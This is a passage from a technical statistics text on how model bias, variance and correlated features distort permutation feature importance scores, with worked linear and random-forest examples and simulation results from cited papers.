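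*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* contains a result that shows how easy this condition is to overlook. The paper assumes that the model ĝ is a perfect predictor and concludes that its permutation importance under squared loss is E[(ĝ(X) − ĝ(X̃))²], the average squared change in its predictions. This identity holds if ĝ equals f on ordinary inputs. But ĝ(X̃) is the model's prediction at the shuffled input, so the score equals the true importance only if ĝ changes between X and X̃ by as much as f does. Two functions can agree on all ordinary inputs and still change by different amounts, as 0 and x1 − x2 do when X2 is an exact copy of X1.

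### The gap and the scatter of single models

The formula describes an average over training samples, but an analyst usually has one fitted model. Its score can lie far from the truth even when the gap is zero. Molnar and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with the usual decomposition of a mean squared error, taken over training samples:

E[(importance of f̂ − true importance)²] = gap² + Var(importance of f̂)

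To see where the scatter comes from, let d(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) be the total error of one fitted model. The derivation above works for this model too, with d in place of b and no variance terms:

importance of f̂ − true importance = E[d(X̃)²] − E[d(X)²] − 2E[(f(X) − f(X̃))·d(X̃)]

The last part is linear in d, so its sign can change from one training sample to the next, and it averages to zero across training samples if the learner is unbiased. The squared errors are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way.

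In the two linear models, the linear part for X1 is −0.38 in one and +0.38 in the other, while the squared errors contribute 0.018 in both. The scores are 1.64 and 2.40, so the mean squared error is 0.145, of which the squared gap makes up only 0.0003. For X2, the linear part is zero because f ignores X2. The two scores are identical, so the error is entirely systematic.

Retraining the model on many training samples and averaging the scores reduces the scatter, but the average settles at the true importance plus the gap. A null feature can receive almost the same positive score every time, which may look like confirmation that it matters. A larger test set doesn't remove the gap either, because it reduces only the Monte Carlo error.

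### What happens as the training sample grows

The gap may not close as the model approaches f on ordinary inputs, because the model can still differ from f on shuffled ones. Guaranteeing that the gap closes requires an assumption that connects the model's error on ordinary inputs to its error on shuffled inputs.

Bénard and colleagues prove that, for random forests, both the held-out permutation score and Breiman's original version converge to E[(f(X) − f(X̃))²], the true marginal importance. They assume that the features' density lies between two positive bounds on the whole hypercube, and the lower bound is the same assumption that keeps f defined on shuffled inputs. They also assume that f is continuous, that the noise is independent of the features and has light tails, and that the trees meet two further conditions. The convergence is in mean absolute error, so the scatter and the test-set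 error go to zero along with the gap.

A short calculation shows why the bounds on the density help. If the density of the features lies between c and C, the density of the shuffled inputs is at most C². At any point, shuffled inputs are therefore at most K = C²/c times as common as ordinary ones, and so

E[d(X̃)²] ≤ K · E[d(X)²].

If the error on ordinary inputs goes to zero, the error on shuffled inputs must also go to zero. But K can be large. For a density between 0.1 and 3, K is 90, so at any given sample size the squared error on shuffled inputs could be up to 90 times the squared error on ordinary inputs.

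The running example has no finite K. Shuffling makes points near (1.5, −1.5) about 270 million times as common, and the factor grows without limit further out. Rescaling both features to the unit interval doesn't help, because the density still falls to zero in two corners of the square. Bénard and colleagues warn that without their assumption a forest may have to predict in regions with no training samples, and that both the forest and its importance scores may then fail to converge to the right values. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. A linear model closes the gap in the running example as its training sample grows, but only because f is also linear and what the model learns along the diagonal determines its predictions everywhere.

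The two conditions on the trees also exclude some common practices. First, f must vary less and less within each cell of an idealised tree as the tree gets deeper. This holds when f is additive, but it can fail when features interact, unless the standard splitting rule is changed slightly. Second, the number of leaves must grow more slowly than the number of rows used for each tree, which rules out trees that keep splitting until every leaf contains a small, fixed number of rows.

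Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, assume independent features instead. They state the assumption for pairs of features, but their proof only works if each feature is independent of all the others together. They also assume that f is bounded, that the forest converges to f, that each tree uses a sample drawn without replacement, and that the shuffle leaves no value in its original place. They prove that the expected score is then exactly zero for a null feature, whatever the sample size and number of trees, and converges to the true importance for a relevant feature.

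Their proof derives the same formula in a different way. The squared errors on shuffled and ordinary inputs cancel, and the only remaining term is the cross term, a covariance between f(X) − f(X̃) and the tree's error at X̃. This term is linear in the error, so averaging it over the trees replaces the errors of the single trees with the error of the forest. Only the forest therefore has to converge to f, even though the score comes from individual trees. The theorem gives no rate, so an analyst can't use it to work out how large the gap is with 500 rows.

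Ramosaj and Pauly simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting, with five relevant and five null features, all independent, and between 50 and 1,000 rows. They used four forms of f, including a discontinuous one. The average scores approached their theoretical values as the sample grew, and those of null features stayed close to zero. With 50 rows, the forest often could not separate weak features from null ones, particularly when the noise was strong. When there were more features than rows, scores were generally somewhat lower and converged more slowly. Since the features were independent, this shortfall must come from a negative cross term, which means the forests understated the effects.

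*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* extends the analysis beyond forests. Under the same density condition, it finds that the error in permutation importance depends linearly on the model's error. It argues that the excess risk, which under squared loss is E[d(X)²], cancels because it appears in both the shuffled and the ordinary loss. By the formula above, the cancellation is exact only when shuffled and ordinary inputs have the same distribution. Otherwise the difference E[d(X̃)²] − E[d(X)²] remains. For a relevant feature, this difference becomes negligible in large samples because the square of a small error is much smaller than the error itself. For a null feature, the linear part is zero, so this difference is the entire gap. The paper calls the density condition strong, since it limits how closely the features can depend on one another.

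### Other losses

The derivation relied on splitting the expected squared loss into noise, bias and variance. In a clean split, the variance does not depend on the target, and the bias depends on the predictions only through one central prediction. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only one family allows a clean split. This family consists of Bregman divergences, which are built from convex functions, and versions of them under an invertible change of variables. It includes squared error and, after a small adjustment that doesn't involve the prediction, cross-entropy.

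Under cross-entropy, all three parts of the gap therefore have counterparts, but the average model is no longer the plain average of the predictions. The central prediction is the one with the smallest expected loss relative to the fitted models, which here means a rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities. If one model gives a patient a 50% probability of disease and another gives 90%, the central prediction is 75%, not 70%. A learner whose plain average is correct can thus still count as biased. With f̄ as the central prediction and k running over the classes, the cross term becomes

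−E[Σₖ (fₖ(X) − fₖ(X̃)) · log(f̄ₖ(X̃)/fₖ(X̃))].

The logarithm in cross-entropy makes errors near probabilities of 0 and 1 count heavily, and the true importance can be infinite. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which the features determine the class exactly. The perfect model has a cross-entropy of zero before shuffling, but afterward it sometimes assigns a probability of zero to the class that occurred, so its loss becomes infinite. A fitted model whose probabilities never come close to 0 or 1 has a finite score, so it underestimates the true importance by an infinite amount.

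Absolute error and the misclassification rate have no clean split into bias and variance. Heskes explains that in earlier definitions, either the terms did not add up to the expected loss or the variance depended on the target. This affects a common use of permutation importance, since Breiman's original score for classification was the increase in misclassifications. The gap still exists under this loss, but greater disagreement among models does not necessarily raise the shuffled error. If most of the fitted models misclassify a shuffled input, more disagreement means that more of them classify it correctly, and the expected error falls.

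## How model bias raises or lowers importance

If a learner produced the same model from every training sample, variance inflation would be zero. The squared-bias difference and the cross term would then make up the whole gap, so this case isolates the effect of bias.

### Flattened and exaggerated effects

Suppose that all features are independent and that the average model is λ·f, where λ is a constant. If λ is below 1, the learner flattens every effect, as penalised and underfitted models tend to do. If λ is above 1, it exaggerates every effect. The bias at x is (λ − 1)·f(x). With independent features only the cross term remains, and here it equals

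2(λ − 1)·E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

For independent features, the true importance is 2·E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)], so the cross term is (λ − 1) times the true importance, and the score is λ times it.

If f(x) = x1 and both X1 and the noise have variance 1, the correct model gives X1 a score of 2. The model 0.5·x1 has a loss of 1.25, which rises to 2.25 after shuffling, so X1 scores only 1. The model 1.5·x1 has the same initial loss, but shuffling raises it to 4.25, so X1 scores 3. The test loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the score is too low or too high. Regressing held-out outcomes on the predictions reveals the direction of the error. The slope is 1/λ, where λ is the model's coefficient on x1, so it is 2 for the first model and 0.67 for the second.

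A single λ would leave the ranking of the features unchanged, but few learners shrink all effects by the same proportion. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. When the features are independent and have variance 1, it moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.3, coefficients of 1 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.1. The stronger feature then gets an importance of 1.4 instead of its true 2, and the weaker one gets 0.08 instead of 0.32.

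A model can't use more information about the target than the data contain, but its score can still exceed the truth. A result by Molnar and colleagues implies that, when features are independent, any fitted model has an importance of

2·E[Cov(f(X), f̂(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

Permutation importance overestimates a feature's true importance if the fitted model f̂ broadly follows the true function f but varies more with the feature than f does. For example, training a model on patients who respond unusually strongly to a drug would make the drug's estimated importance too high for the general population.

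### Models of the wrong form

A misspecified learner can't represent f however much data it receives. In the earlier example, Y is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip is correlated with Y, so a linear regression predicts 0.5 for every case. Each flip has a true importance of 0.5 but scores 0, because the cross term is −0.5. Ewald and colleagues give a suboptimal fit as one reason a score of zero doesn't prove independence.

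An R² of zero would reveal this failure, but a strong effect from another feature can keep R² high. Let f(x) = 3·x3 + x1·x2, with three independent standard normal features and noise of variance 1. A linear model reaches an R² of 0.82, close to the 0.91 of f. Yet X1 and X2 each get an importance score of 0 under the linear model, while their true importance is 2 each.

With independent features, a linear or additive model that fits as well as its form allows never overstates importance. If gⱼ(Xⱼ) is the part of the model's prediction that depends on Xⱼ, least squares makes Cov(f(X), gⱼ(Xⱼ)) equal to Var(gⱼ(Xⱼ)). The score is therefore 2·Var(gⱼ(Xⱼ)), which can't exceed the true importance.

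This guarantee fails when features are dependent. Let Y = X1² + ε, and let X2 be X1² plus independent noise of variance 0.5, so that X2 is a null feature. A linear model can't use X1, which is uncorrelated with Y, so it fits 0.2 + 0.8·x2. Permutation importance is then 3.2 for X2 and 0 for X1, while the true values are 0 and 4. The model's R² is 0.53, compared with 0.67 for f.

### Dividing an effect between correlated features

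A learner can assign importance to a null feature even when it fits models of the right form. In the running example, suppose f(x) = x1 but the average model is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. The bias is then b(x) = 0.5·(x2 − x1).

On ordinary inputs, X2 − X1 has variance 0.2, so the expected squared bias is 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05. Shuffling either feature raises the variance of the difference to 2 and the expected squared bias to 0.5. The squared-bias difference is therefore +0.45 for both features.

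The cross term for X1 is −2·E[(X1 − X̃1) · 0.5·(X2 − X̃1)]. Expanding the brackets gives four products. Only X1·X2 and X̃1² have nonzero means, 0.9 and 1, so the cross term is −1.9. The cross term for the null feature X2 is zero.

| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| True importance | 2 | 0 |
| Squared-bias difference | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Cross term | −1.9 | 0 |
| Importance of the average model | 0.55 | 0.45 |

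X1 loses almost three quarters of its importance, and X2, which has no effect of its own, scores nearly as high. If the learner moved about 0.53 of the weight to X2 instead of 0.5, X2 would rank first.

In larger groups of correlated features, every score can fall close to zero. Suppose ten features all have correlation 0.9 with one another, only X1 affects Y, and the average model gives each a weight of 0.1. X1 then scores 0.04, although its true importance is 2, and each of the other nine scores 0.02. An analyst could dismiss the whole group, although it contains all the available information about Y. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes how such low scores arise when different combinations of features predict equally well, and cites Efron's analysis of gene activity in prostate cancer as an example.

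### Why good test accuracy does not certify the scores

The model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has a test loss of 1.05, where the minimum possible is 1, and an R² of 0.475, where the maximum possible is 0.5. Few analysts would suspect a model this close to the optimum. Regressing outcomes on predictions wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the slope is exactly 1.

Stronger correlation makes the mismatch worse. The same model has these scores at other correlations:

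| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Excess test loss | Importance of X1 (truth 2) | Importance of X2 (truth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.495 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the excess loss goes to zero, but X1's importance score stays about 1.5 below its true importance. Test loss alone therefore cannot bound the error in importance. It measures the squared bias on inputs where X1 and X2 are nearly equal, while the importance score also depends on predictions for shuffled inputs, where the two often differ.

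Fisher and colleagues measure this ambiguity. They take all models of a given class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance, known as a Rashomon set, and report the lowest and highest importance among them. They call this range model class reliance, and show how to compute it for regularised linear models and for regression with kernels, which can fit curves. In the running example, linear models with an excess loss of at most 0.05 give X1 an importance between 0.55 and 4.35, and X2 an importance between −0.02 and 0.45. The model 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 gives X1 its highest importance, yet it predicts exactly as well as the model that divides the effect. Both ranges contain the true importance, but the range for X1 is wide because the test loss does little to constrain how much a model relies on X1.

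In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, an accurate linear model gave high importance to two irrelevant features, X1 and X2, because it had learned the stray term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. The model had a test R² of 0.9966 and a mean squared error of 0.0103. Shuffling X1 or X2 adds about 0.26 to the loss through the stray term alone, which is 25 times the model's test error. A random forest trained on the same 7,000 rows had a larger error, 0.0189, but its scores did not make the two features look relevant. But the stray term comes from variance rather than bias, since the linear model could represent f exactly and the ordinary least squares estimates of these two coefficients would average zero over repeated samples.

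*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* tests whether more accurate models give more accurate importance scores. The experiment compared single neural networks and decision trees with ensembles that average many of them, using three benchmark functions with 20 features, 512 rows and 100 random seeds. The ensembles had a substantially higher R², but their permutation importance was barely more accurate. Bias is a plausible explanation, because averaging models reduces their variance but not their bias. The benchmark can't show biases that persist in large samples, since it treats the importance scores of models trained on 100,000 rows as the truth.

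The paper attributes the small gain to the linear dependence of importance on the model's error. When that error is small, the linear term shrinks more slowly than the squared error in the excess loss, so test loss can look almost perfect well before the importance scores are right. The paper's discussion of conditional shuffling states the opposite, that the linear term typically vanishes faster.

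### Which learners divide an effect

Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. That sum is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). Splitting the effect evenly halves the penalty and raises the loss by only 0.05, so even a mild penalty shifts weight to X2.

Early stopping has a similar effect for a different reason. Many learning algorithms start with all weights at zero and adjust them in small steps, and analysts often stop training early to prevent overfitting. In the running example, the sum of the two weights approaches its final value 19 times as fast as their difference, because the features are strongly positively correlated. With steps of size 0.1, the sum reaches 90% of its final value after 11 steps, but the difference takes 230. A model stopped between those points has close to the final total weight but splits it more evenly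 between the two features than a fully trained model would, so it is harder to tell which one matters.

Random forests divide effects between correlated features because they choose each split from a random subset of the features. When X1 is missing from the subset, the tree splits on X2 instead. In a simplified forest where each tree uses one feature drawn at random, half the trees predict x1 and half predict 0.9·x2, so the forest predicts 0.5·x1 + 0.45·x2.

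The lasso is different because its penalty is the same for weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so splitting the effect between the two features doesn't lower the penalty. With unlimited data, the lasso gives X2 a weight of exactly zero in the running example and only shrinks the weight of X1.

| Learner, with unlimited data | Average model | Excess test loss | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
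| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.73·x1 + 0.23·x2 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| Early stopping after 20 steps | 0.58·x1 + 0.40·x2 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Simplified forest | 0.5·x1 + 0.45·x2 | 0.05 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.1 | 0.9·x1 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0 |

The lasso has the opposite weakness when both features matter. Gregorutti and colleagues cite work by Bühlmann and others showing that it tends to keep one randomly selected member of a correlated group and discard most of the rest, even if they are relevant. Suppose f(x) = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and the lasso keeps only X1, with a weight of 0.95. X1 then scores 1.8 and X2 scores 0, although the true importance of each is 0.5. With another training sample, the lasso may keep X2 instead.

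The simplified forest's scores of 0.595 and 0.405 exactly equal the two features' Shapley effects. This gives some support to the letter *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, which argues that a high forest score for a correlated feature with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance. But the match depends on the simplification. Breiman's version, which scores each tree separately, would give 1 and 0.81 for the same forest, because differences between the trees' predictions add 0.405 to each score. The ridge and early-stopping scores change with the penalty and the number of steps, so they depend on the analyst's settings as much as on the data.

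### Measured division in random forests

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated data from a linear model with twelve features. The first four had correlation 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Each of these last eight features was independent of every other feature. They varied the number of candidate features per split and repeated the simulation 500 times.

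When the trees had several candidate features to choose from, their first splits used X4, which has no effect, more often than X5, which has a coefficient of −5. This happened because the first split depends only on each feature's own association with Y, and X4 has a covariance of 10.8 with Y through the three features it is correlated with, compared with −5 for X5. Later splits take earlier ones into account, and in those splits the correlated features lost most of their advantage, but X3 and X4 were still used more often than X7 and X8.

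The importance scores followed the same pattern. By the formula for additive functions, the true marginal importance is 50 for X1, X2, X5 and X6, 8 for X3 and X7, and 0 for the rest, regardless of the correlation between features. Strobl and colleagues found that the forests greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated features, especially when each split considered few candidate features.

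Division explains why X4 scores too high, but it should also lower the scores of X1 and X2, so it doesn't explain the whole result. Flattening may explain part of the rest. Trees split on the uncorrelated features less often and further down, so they probably learn less of those features' effects. Strobl and colleagues suggest that this is why the uncorrelated features remained at a disadvantage even under conditional shuffling.

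Gregorutti and colleagues found no such distortion. They gave two features the same correlation of 0.7 with Y, varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1, and trained forests of 1,000 trees. The scores, averaged over 100 simulations, followed the theoretical curve. The scores also matched the theory in groups of up to 62 features. But all the features in a group had equal effects, so a learner that divides the effect equally among them reproduces f. The experiment therefore confirms the theory for equal effects but can't reveal the bias that arises when effects differ.

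### Detecting and reducing the bias

Bias on ordinary inputs shows up in the residuals, the differences between held-out outcomes and predictions. For the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, a regression of the residuals on both features has expected coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. Their standard error is about 0.23 with 100 held-out rows and 0.10 with 500, so a moderate test set can be enough to detect that the model has split the weight between the features, even when the split barely affects the test loss. Adding the fitted correction to the model removes the bias but brings back some of the variance that the penalty had suppressed. The regression works here because both f and the model are linear. It can't detect errors that a forest makes only in regions without data.

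Another check is to compare different kinds of model. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extend Rashomon sets to cover several model classes and all their hyperparameter settings. They find that importance can vary substantially between classes with nearly equal accuracy, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through a single class. If the scores differ between classes, at least some of them are wrong as estimates of the true importance. Scores that agree can still be wrong, because ridge regression, early-stopped networks and forests all err in the same direction when they divide effects among features.

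*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting permutation importance scores that extrapolation has made unreliable, and reports that it worked on simulated and real data. The test doesn't address every kind of model bias. For example, a model that flattens the effects of independent features gives them scores that are too low, even though it isn't extrapolating.

Averaging scores over many good models instead of relying on one, as *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) proposes, helps only partly. The models 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 err in opposite directions, so averaging them recovers f, but averaging their scores gives 2.45 for X1 and leaves X2 at 0.45. If every model in the collection splits the effect between X1 and X2, neither averaging the models nor averaging their scores helps.

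Analysts can also reduce the bias itself by lowering the penalty, training for longer or giving each split more candidate features, though these changes may reduce accuracy. Strobl and colleagues note that the usual number of candidates is often best for prediction. An analyst who tunes a forest only for accuracy may therefore choose a setting that distorts the importance scores. Strobl and colleagues advise trying other values when features are correlated, but they also found that scores varied more between simulated data sets when each split had many candidates. Molnar and colleagues call for a better understanding of how specific biases affect importance, and no general correction is available.

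If the question is about a group of features, shuffling them together avoids most of the problem. Moving the values of X1 and X2 as pairs keeps them consistent with each other. The model that splits the effect equally then gives the pair a score of 1.9, when the true value is 2, and the group of ten scores 1.82 instead of nearly zero. The joint score can't show which feature in the group has the effect.

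## How variance on shuffled inputs inflates importance

If f is linear, a linear model fitted by least squares has no model bias at any point, even far from the data, because its coefficients are right on average and they determine every prediction. The squared-bias difference and the cross term are therefore zero, so the gap consists only of variance inflation.

### The size of the inflation

In the running example, write the fitted model as β̂1·x1 + β̂2·x2. Its coefficient errors are e1 = β̂1 − 1 and e2 = β̂2. With n training rows, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ between the features, each error has a variance of about σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)), and their covariance is −ρ times that. The model variance at a point x is therefore

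v(x) = σ²·(x1² − 2ρ·x1·x2 + x2²) / (n(1 − ρ²)).

On ordinary inputs, x1² and x2² average 1 and x1·x2 averages ρ, so the bracket averages 2 − 2ρ² and v averages 2σ²/n, whatever the correlation. After either feature is shuffled, x1·x2 averages zero. The bracket then averages 2, and v averages 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). The difference is the variance inflation:

2ρ²σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)).

The true coefficients don't appear in this formula, so the inflation is the same for X1 and for X2. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, it takes these values:

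| Correlation | Average v, ordinary inputs | Average v, shuffled inputs | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.005 | 0.985 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the expected score is 0.085 for the null feature X2 and 2.085 for X1. (These values exclude the effect of chance variation in the sample correlation, which raises 0.085 to about 0.088.) The inflation accounts for all of X2's expected score, but it hardly matters for X1, whose score varies between training samples with a standard deviation of about 0.85.

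With more than two features, the inflation for feature j is (2σ²/n)·R²ⱼ/(1 − R²ⱼ), where R²ⱼ is the share of that feature's variance that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. Statisticians use 1/(1 − R²ⱼ), the variance inflation factor, as a warning sign of unstable coefficients. For ten features with pairwise correlations of 0.9, R²ⱼ is 0.89 and each feature's measured importance rises by 0.16.

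The inflation is proportional to the noise variance and falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training rows. Getting it below 0.01 takes about 850 rows at a correlation of 0.9 and almost 10,000 at 0.99.

### Why the errors stop cancelling

At the point (1.5, 1.5) the prediction error is 1.5·(e1 + e2), and at (1.5, −1.5) it is 1.5·(e1 − e2). Nearly all the training data lie close to the diagonal, where the two features are almost equal, so the model can estimate the sum of the coefficients well but not their difference. With 100 rows and a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.10 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference.

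If a sample gives a β̂1 of 0.8 instead of 1, β̂2 will therefore usually be near 0.2. On ordinary inputs the two errors nearly cancel, because x1 and x2 rise and fall together. Shuffling can pair a high x1 with a low x2, and then the errors add together. The standard deviation of the prediction is 0.15 at (x1, x2) = (1.5, 1.5) and 0.67 at (1.5, −1.5).

The fitted model is like a flat board resting on a narrow strip of points. The strip fixes the board's height and lengthwise slope, but the board can tilt sideways with little effect on the fit. A slight tilt greatly changes the board's height far from the strip, where marginal shuffling puts many of the points.

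### More test rows don't remove it

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, examined what happens to the score of a null feature when the training set stays fixed and the test set grows. They assumed that f and the fitted model are both linear. Most of the terms in the score average out at a rate of one over the square root of the number of test rows, but one term has a nonzero limit. In the running example, that limit is

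2ρ·β̂2·(1 − β̂1).

The model 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 gives X2 a score of 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.018, the same as before. Adding test rows only makes the estimate of this score more precise. Chamma and colleagues conclude that a significance test based on the score will produce false positives.

Their derivation proves that the limit isn't zero but doesn't determine its sign. For example, the model 1.05·x1 + 0.05·x2 gives X2 a slightly negative score. Under least squares, however, the two coefficient errors usually have opposite signs, which makes the limit positive. This happens in 86% of training samples when the correlation is 0.9 and in 67% when it is 0.5, regardless of sample size.

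The analysis contradicts a claim in *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models* (Mi, Zou and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced PermFIT, a test that divides a feature's held-out permutation importance by its standard error and computes a p-value from the normal distribution. Mi, Zou and colleagues wrote that the error terms for a feature with no association should converge to zero as the sample grows, given "universal consistency", meaning that the fitted model approaches f whatever the distribution of the data. They saw overfitting in finite samples as the remaining danger, so they trained and scored the model on separate rows.

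The two papers' results concern different limits. Mi and colleagues let the whole data set grow, including the training rows, and X2's score then does go to zero under least squares. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) observed the same for more flexible learners in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*. They simulated Y = X1² + noise with a null feature X2, and every method relied less on X2 as the sample grew. With 1,000 rows, X2's score was close to zero for most learners that could fit the curve. Support vector regression and nearest neighbours still relied on it slightly when the correlation was very high.

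But a test is valid only if the score shrinks faster than its standard error, and under least squares it doesn't. With m test rows and one shuffle, the standard error of X2's score is about 2√2·σ·|β̂2|/√m. Since β̂2 is of order 1/√n, the standard error is of order 1/√(nm), while the expected score is of order 1/n. If the training and test sets grow in proportion, both fall at the same rate, and their ratio does not converge to zero.

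The false-positive rate in large samples therefore depends on the ratio of test rows to training rows. Suppose an analyst runs a one-sided test at the 5% level for whether X2 has positive importance in the running example. With an 80/20 train-test split, the analyst finds X2 important in about 16% of data sets. The rate is 33% when the two sets are the same size, and it approaches 86% as the test set grows further relative to the training set. A larger test set raises the rate because the fitted model really does rely on X2, and more test rows make that reliance easier to detect.

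### False-positive rates in simulations

The evidence comes from PermFIT's own simulations, in which Mi and colleagues generated 100 features in ten blocks of ten, with equal correlation within each block and none between blocks. One feature in each of the first five blocks affected the target, which left 45 null features correlated with a causal feature and 50 correlated only with other null features. They ran the test at the 5% level with an 80/20 split, on 100 simulated data sets per setting.

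When all features were independent, the test declared between 4.6% and 6.1% of null features important, close to the intended rate. At a within-block correlation of 0.8 the rates were as follows:

| Null features | Rows | Neural networks | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with a causal feature | 1,000 | 18.8% | 31.6% | 27.7% |
| Correlated with a causal feature | 5,000 | 20.7% | 75.3% | 68.2% |
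| Correlated only with null features | 1,000 | 9.7% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Correlated only with null features | 5,000 | 9.2% | 3.3% | 34.8% |

For comparison, the calculation above gives about 14% for least squares with these blocks and this split, for both groups of null features and both sample sizes. The neural networks come closest to this pattern. Their rate for features correlated with a causal one was 16.4% with 300 rows, and nearly seventeen times as much data did not improve it.

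The random forest's rate more than doubled between 1,000 and 5,000 rows, but only for null features correlated with a causal feature. Bias is the likely reason. When a forest attributes part of a causal feature's effect to a correlated null feature, the resulting error shrinks more slowly than the standard error as rows are added. That bias can't explain the support vector machine's 34.8%, because none of the features in those blocks has an effect, so variance is a more plausible cause.

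Mi and colleagues describe the inference as valid, and their results support this for independent features. With correlated features, the networks had the lowest rate of the three learners, but it was still about four times the intended 5%.

Chamma and colleagues repeated this design with 300 rows and also found that the error rate of PermFIT with a neural network rose above 5% as the correlation increased. It was still above 5% in a simulation with 10,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.8. Conditional shuffling kept the error rate at 5% in both. The ranking of the features was affected far less than the error rate. In the 300-row experiment, both kinds of shuffling separated causal from null features almost equally well, which is expected if the inflation is small compared with the real effects.

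The size of this problem in practice depends on the data. Chamma and colleagues also simulated outcomes from 671 real variables on 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Marginal shuffling kept false positives to the 5% level there, which they attribute to low correlations between most of the variables. When they predicted the volunteers' actual ages, marginal shuffling found 66 brain measurements important, and conditional shuffling rejected 16 of them. Nobody knows which of those 16 are truly null, but one would expect spurious findings among correlated brain measurements.

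### Scoring on the training data

Everything so far assumed held-out rows. Scoring a model on the rows that trained it adds a separate inflation, which occurs even when the features are independent. Hooker and Mentch give a theorem from which its size follows for least squares. If one computes permutation importance on the training data and averages over all possible shuffles, the score per row is exactly

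2·β̂ⱼ²·s²ⱼ,

where s²ⱼ is the sample variance of the feature. The proof splits the rise in loss into the squared change in the predictions and a product of that change with the residuals. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every feature in the training sample, so the product averages to zero and only the squared change remains.

The formula resembles the true importance of a linear function, 2·βⱼ²·Var(Xⱼ), but it contains the square of an estimate. The expected value of β̂ⱼ² is βⱼ² plus the variance of β̂ⱼ, so in the running example the expected score exceeds the truth by 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). That is 2σ²/n more than the excess on held-out rows. At a correlation of 0.9 with 100 rows, X2's score breaks down as follows:

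| | Held-out rows | Training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Expected loss after shuffling X2 | 1.105 | 1.085 |
| Expected importance of X2 | 0.085 | 0.105 |

The extra 0.02 comes from fitted noise. Each coefficient lets least squares fit a little of the noise in the training targets, which lowers the training loss by 2σ²/n relative to the held-out loss. Shuffling a feature destroys its coefficient's fit to that noise, and the resulting increase in training loss is included in the importance score. With independent features, a null feature has an expected score of 0 on held-out rows and 0.02 on training rows. The training score can't be negative because it is a square, so repeating the shuffle would never reveal that the feature is null.

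The theorem implies sizeable inflation in a small, noisy data set. Hooker and Mentch conclude from it that linear models give accurate importance scores whatever the correlation. This was true in their simulation, which used 2,000 rows and deliberately small noise, with a variance of 0.01. With those settings and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives an inflation of less than a three-thousandth of the importance of a feature with coefficient 1.

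Flexible models can fit far more noise than a linear regression with two coefficients. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts the target of the closest training row. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent and the sample is very large. On the training rows, each point is its own nearest neighbour, so the loss is zero. After X2 is shuffled, the nearest neighbour is usually another row with its own noise, and the loss rises to 2. X2, the null feature, therefore scores 2, and X1 scores 4. On held-out rows, X2 scores 0 and X1 scores 2, which are the correct values. More training data wouldn't correct the training scores, because the model would memorise the new noise too.

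### Averaging models

Averaging the predictions of several models lowers their variance and therefore the variance inflation, but averaging their importance scores does not reduce the inflation. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 rows and fits ten least-squares models to 100 rows each. The average of the ten models has a tenth of the variance of each, so its expected score for X2 is about 0.0085, the same as for one model fitted to all 1,000 rows. The average of the ten separate scores is more stable than any one of them, but its expected value is still 0.085.

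*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* makes this distinction for ensembles in general. For squared loss, one can write down the difference exactly. Let S(x) be the average squared distance between the individual predictions at x and the ensemble's prediction. Then

average of the scores = score of the ensemble + {E[S(X̃)] − E[S(X)]}.

The term in braces measures how much more the models' predictions differ on shuffled inputs than on ordinary ones. For the pair 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 1.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, whose average is x1, S averages 0.002 on ordinary inputs and 0.02 on shuffled ones. The difference, 0.018, is the permutation importance of X2 in each model.

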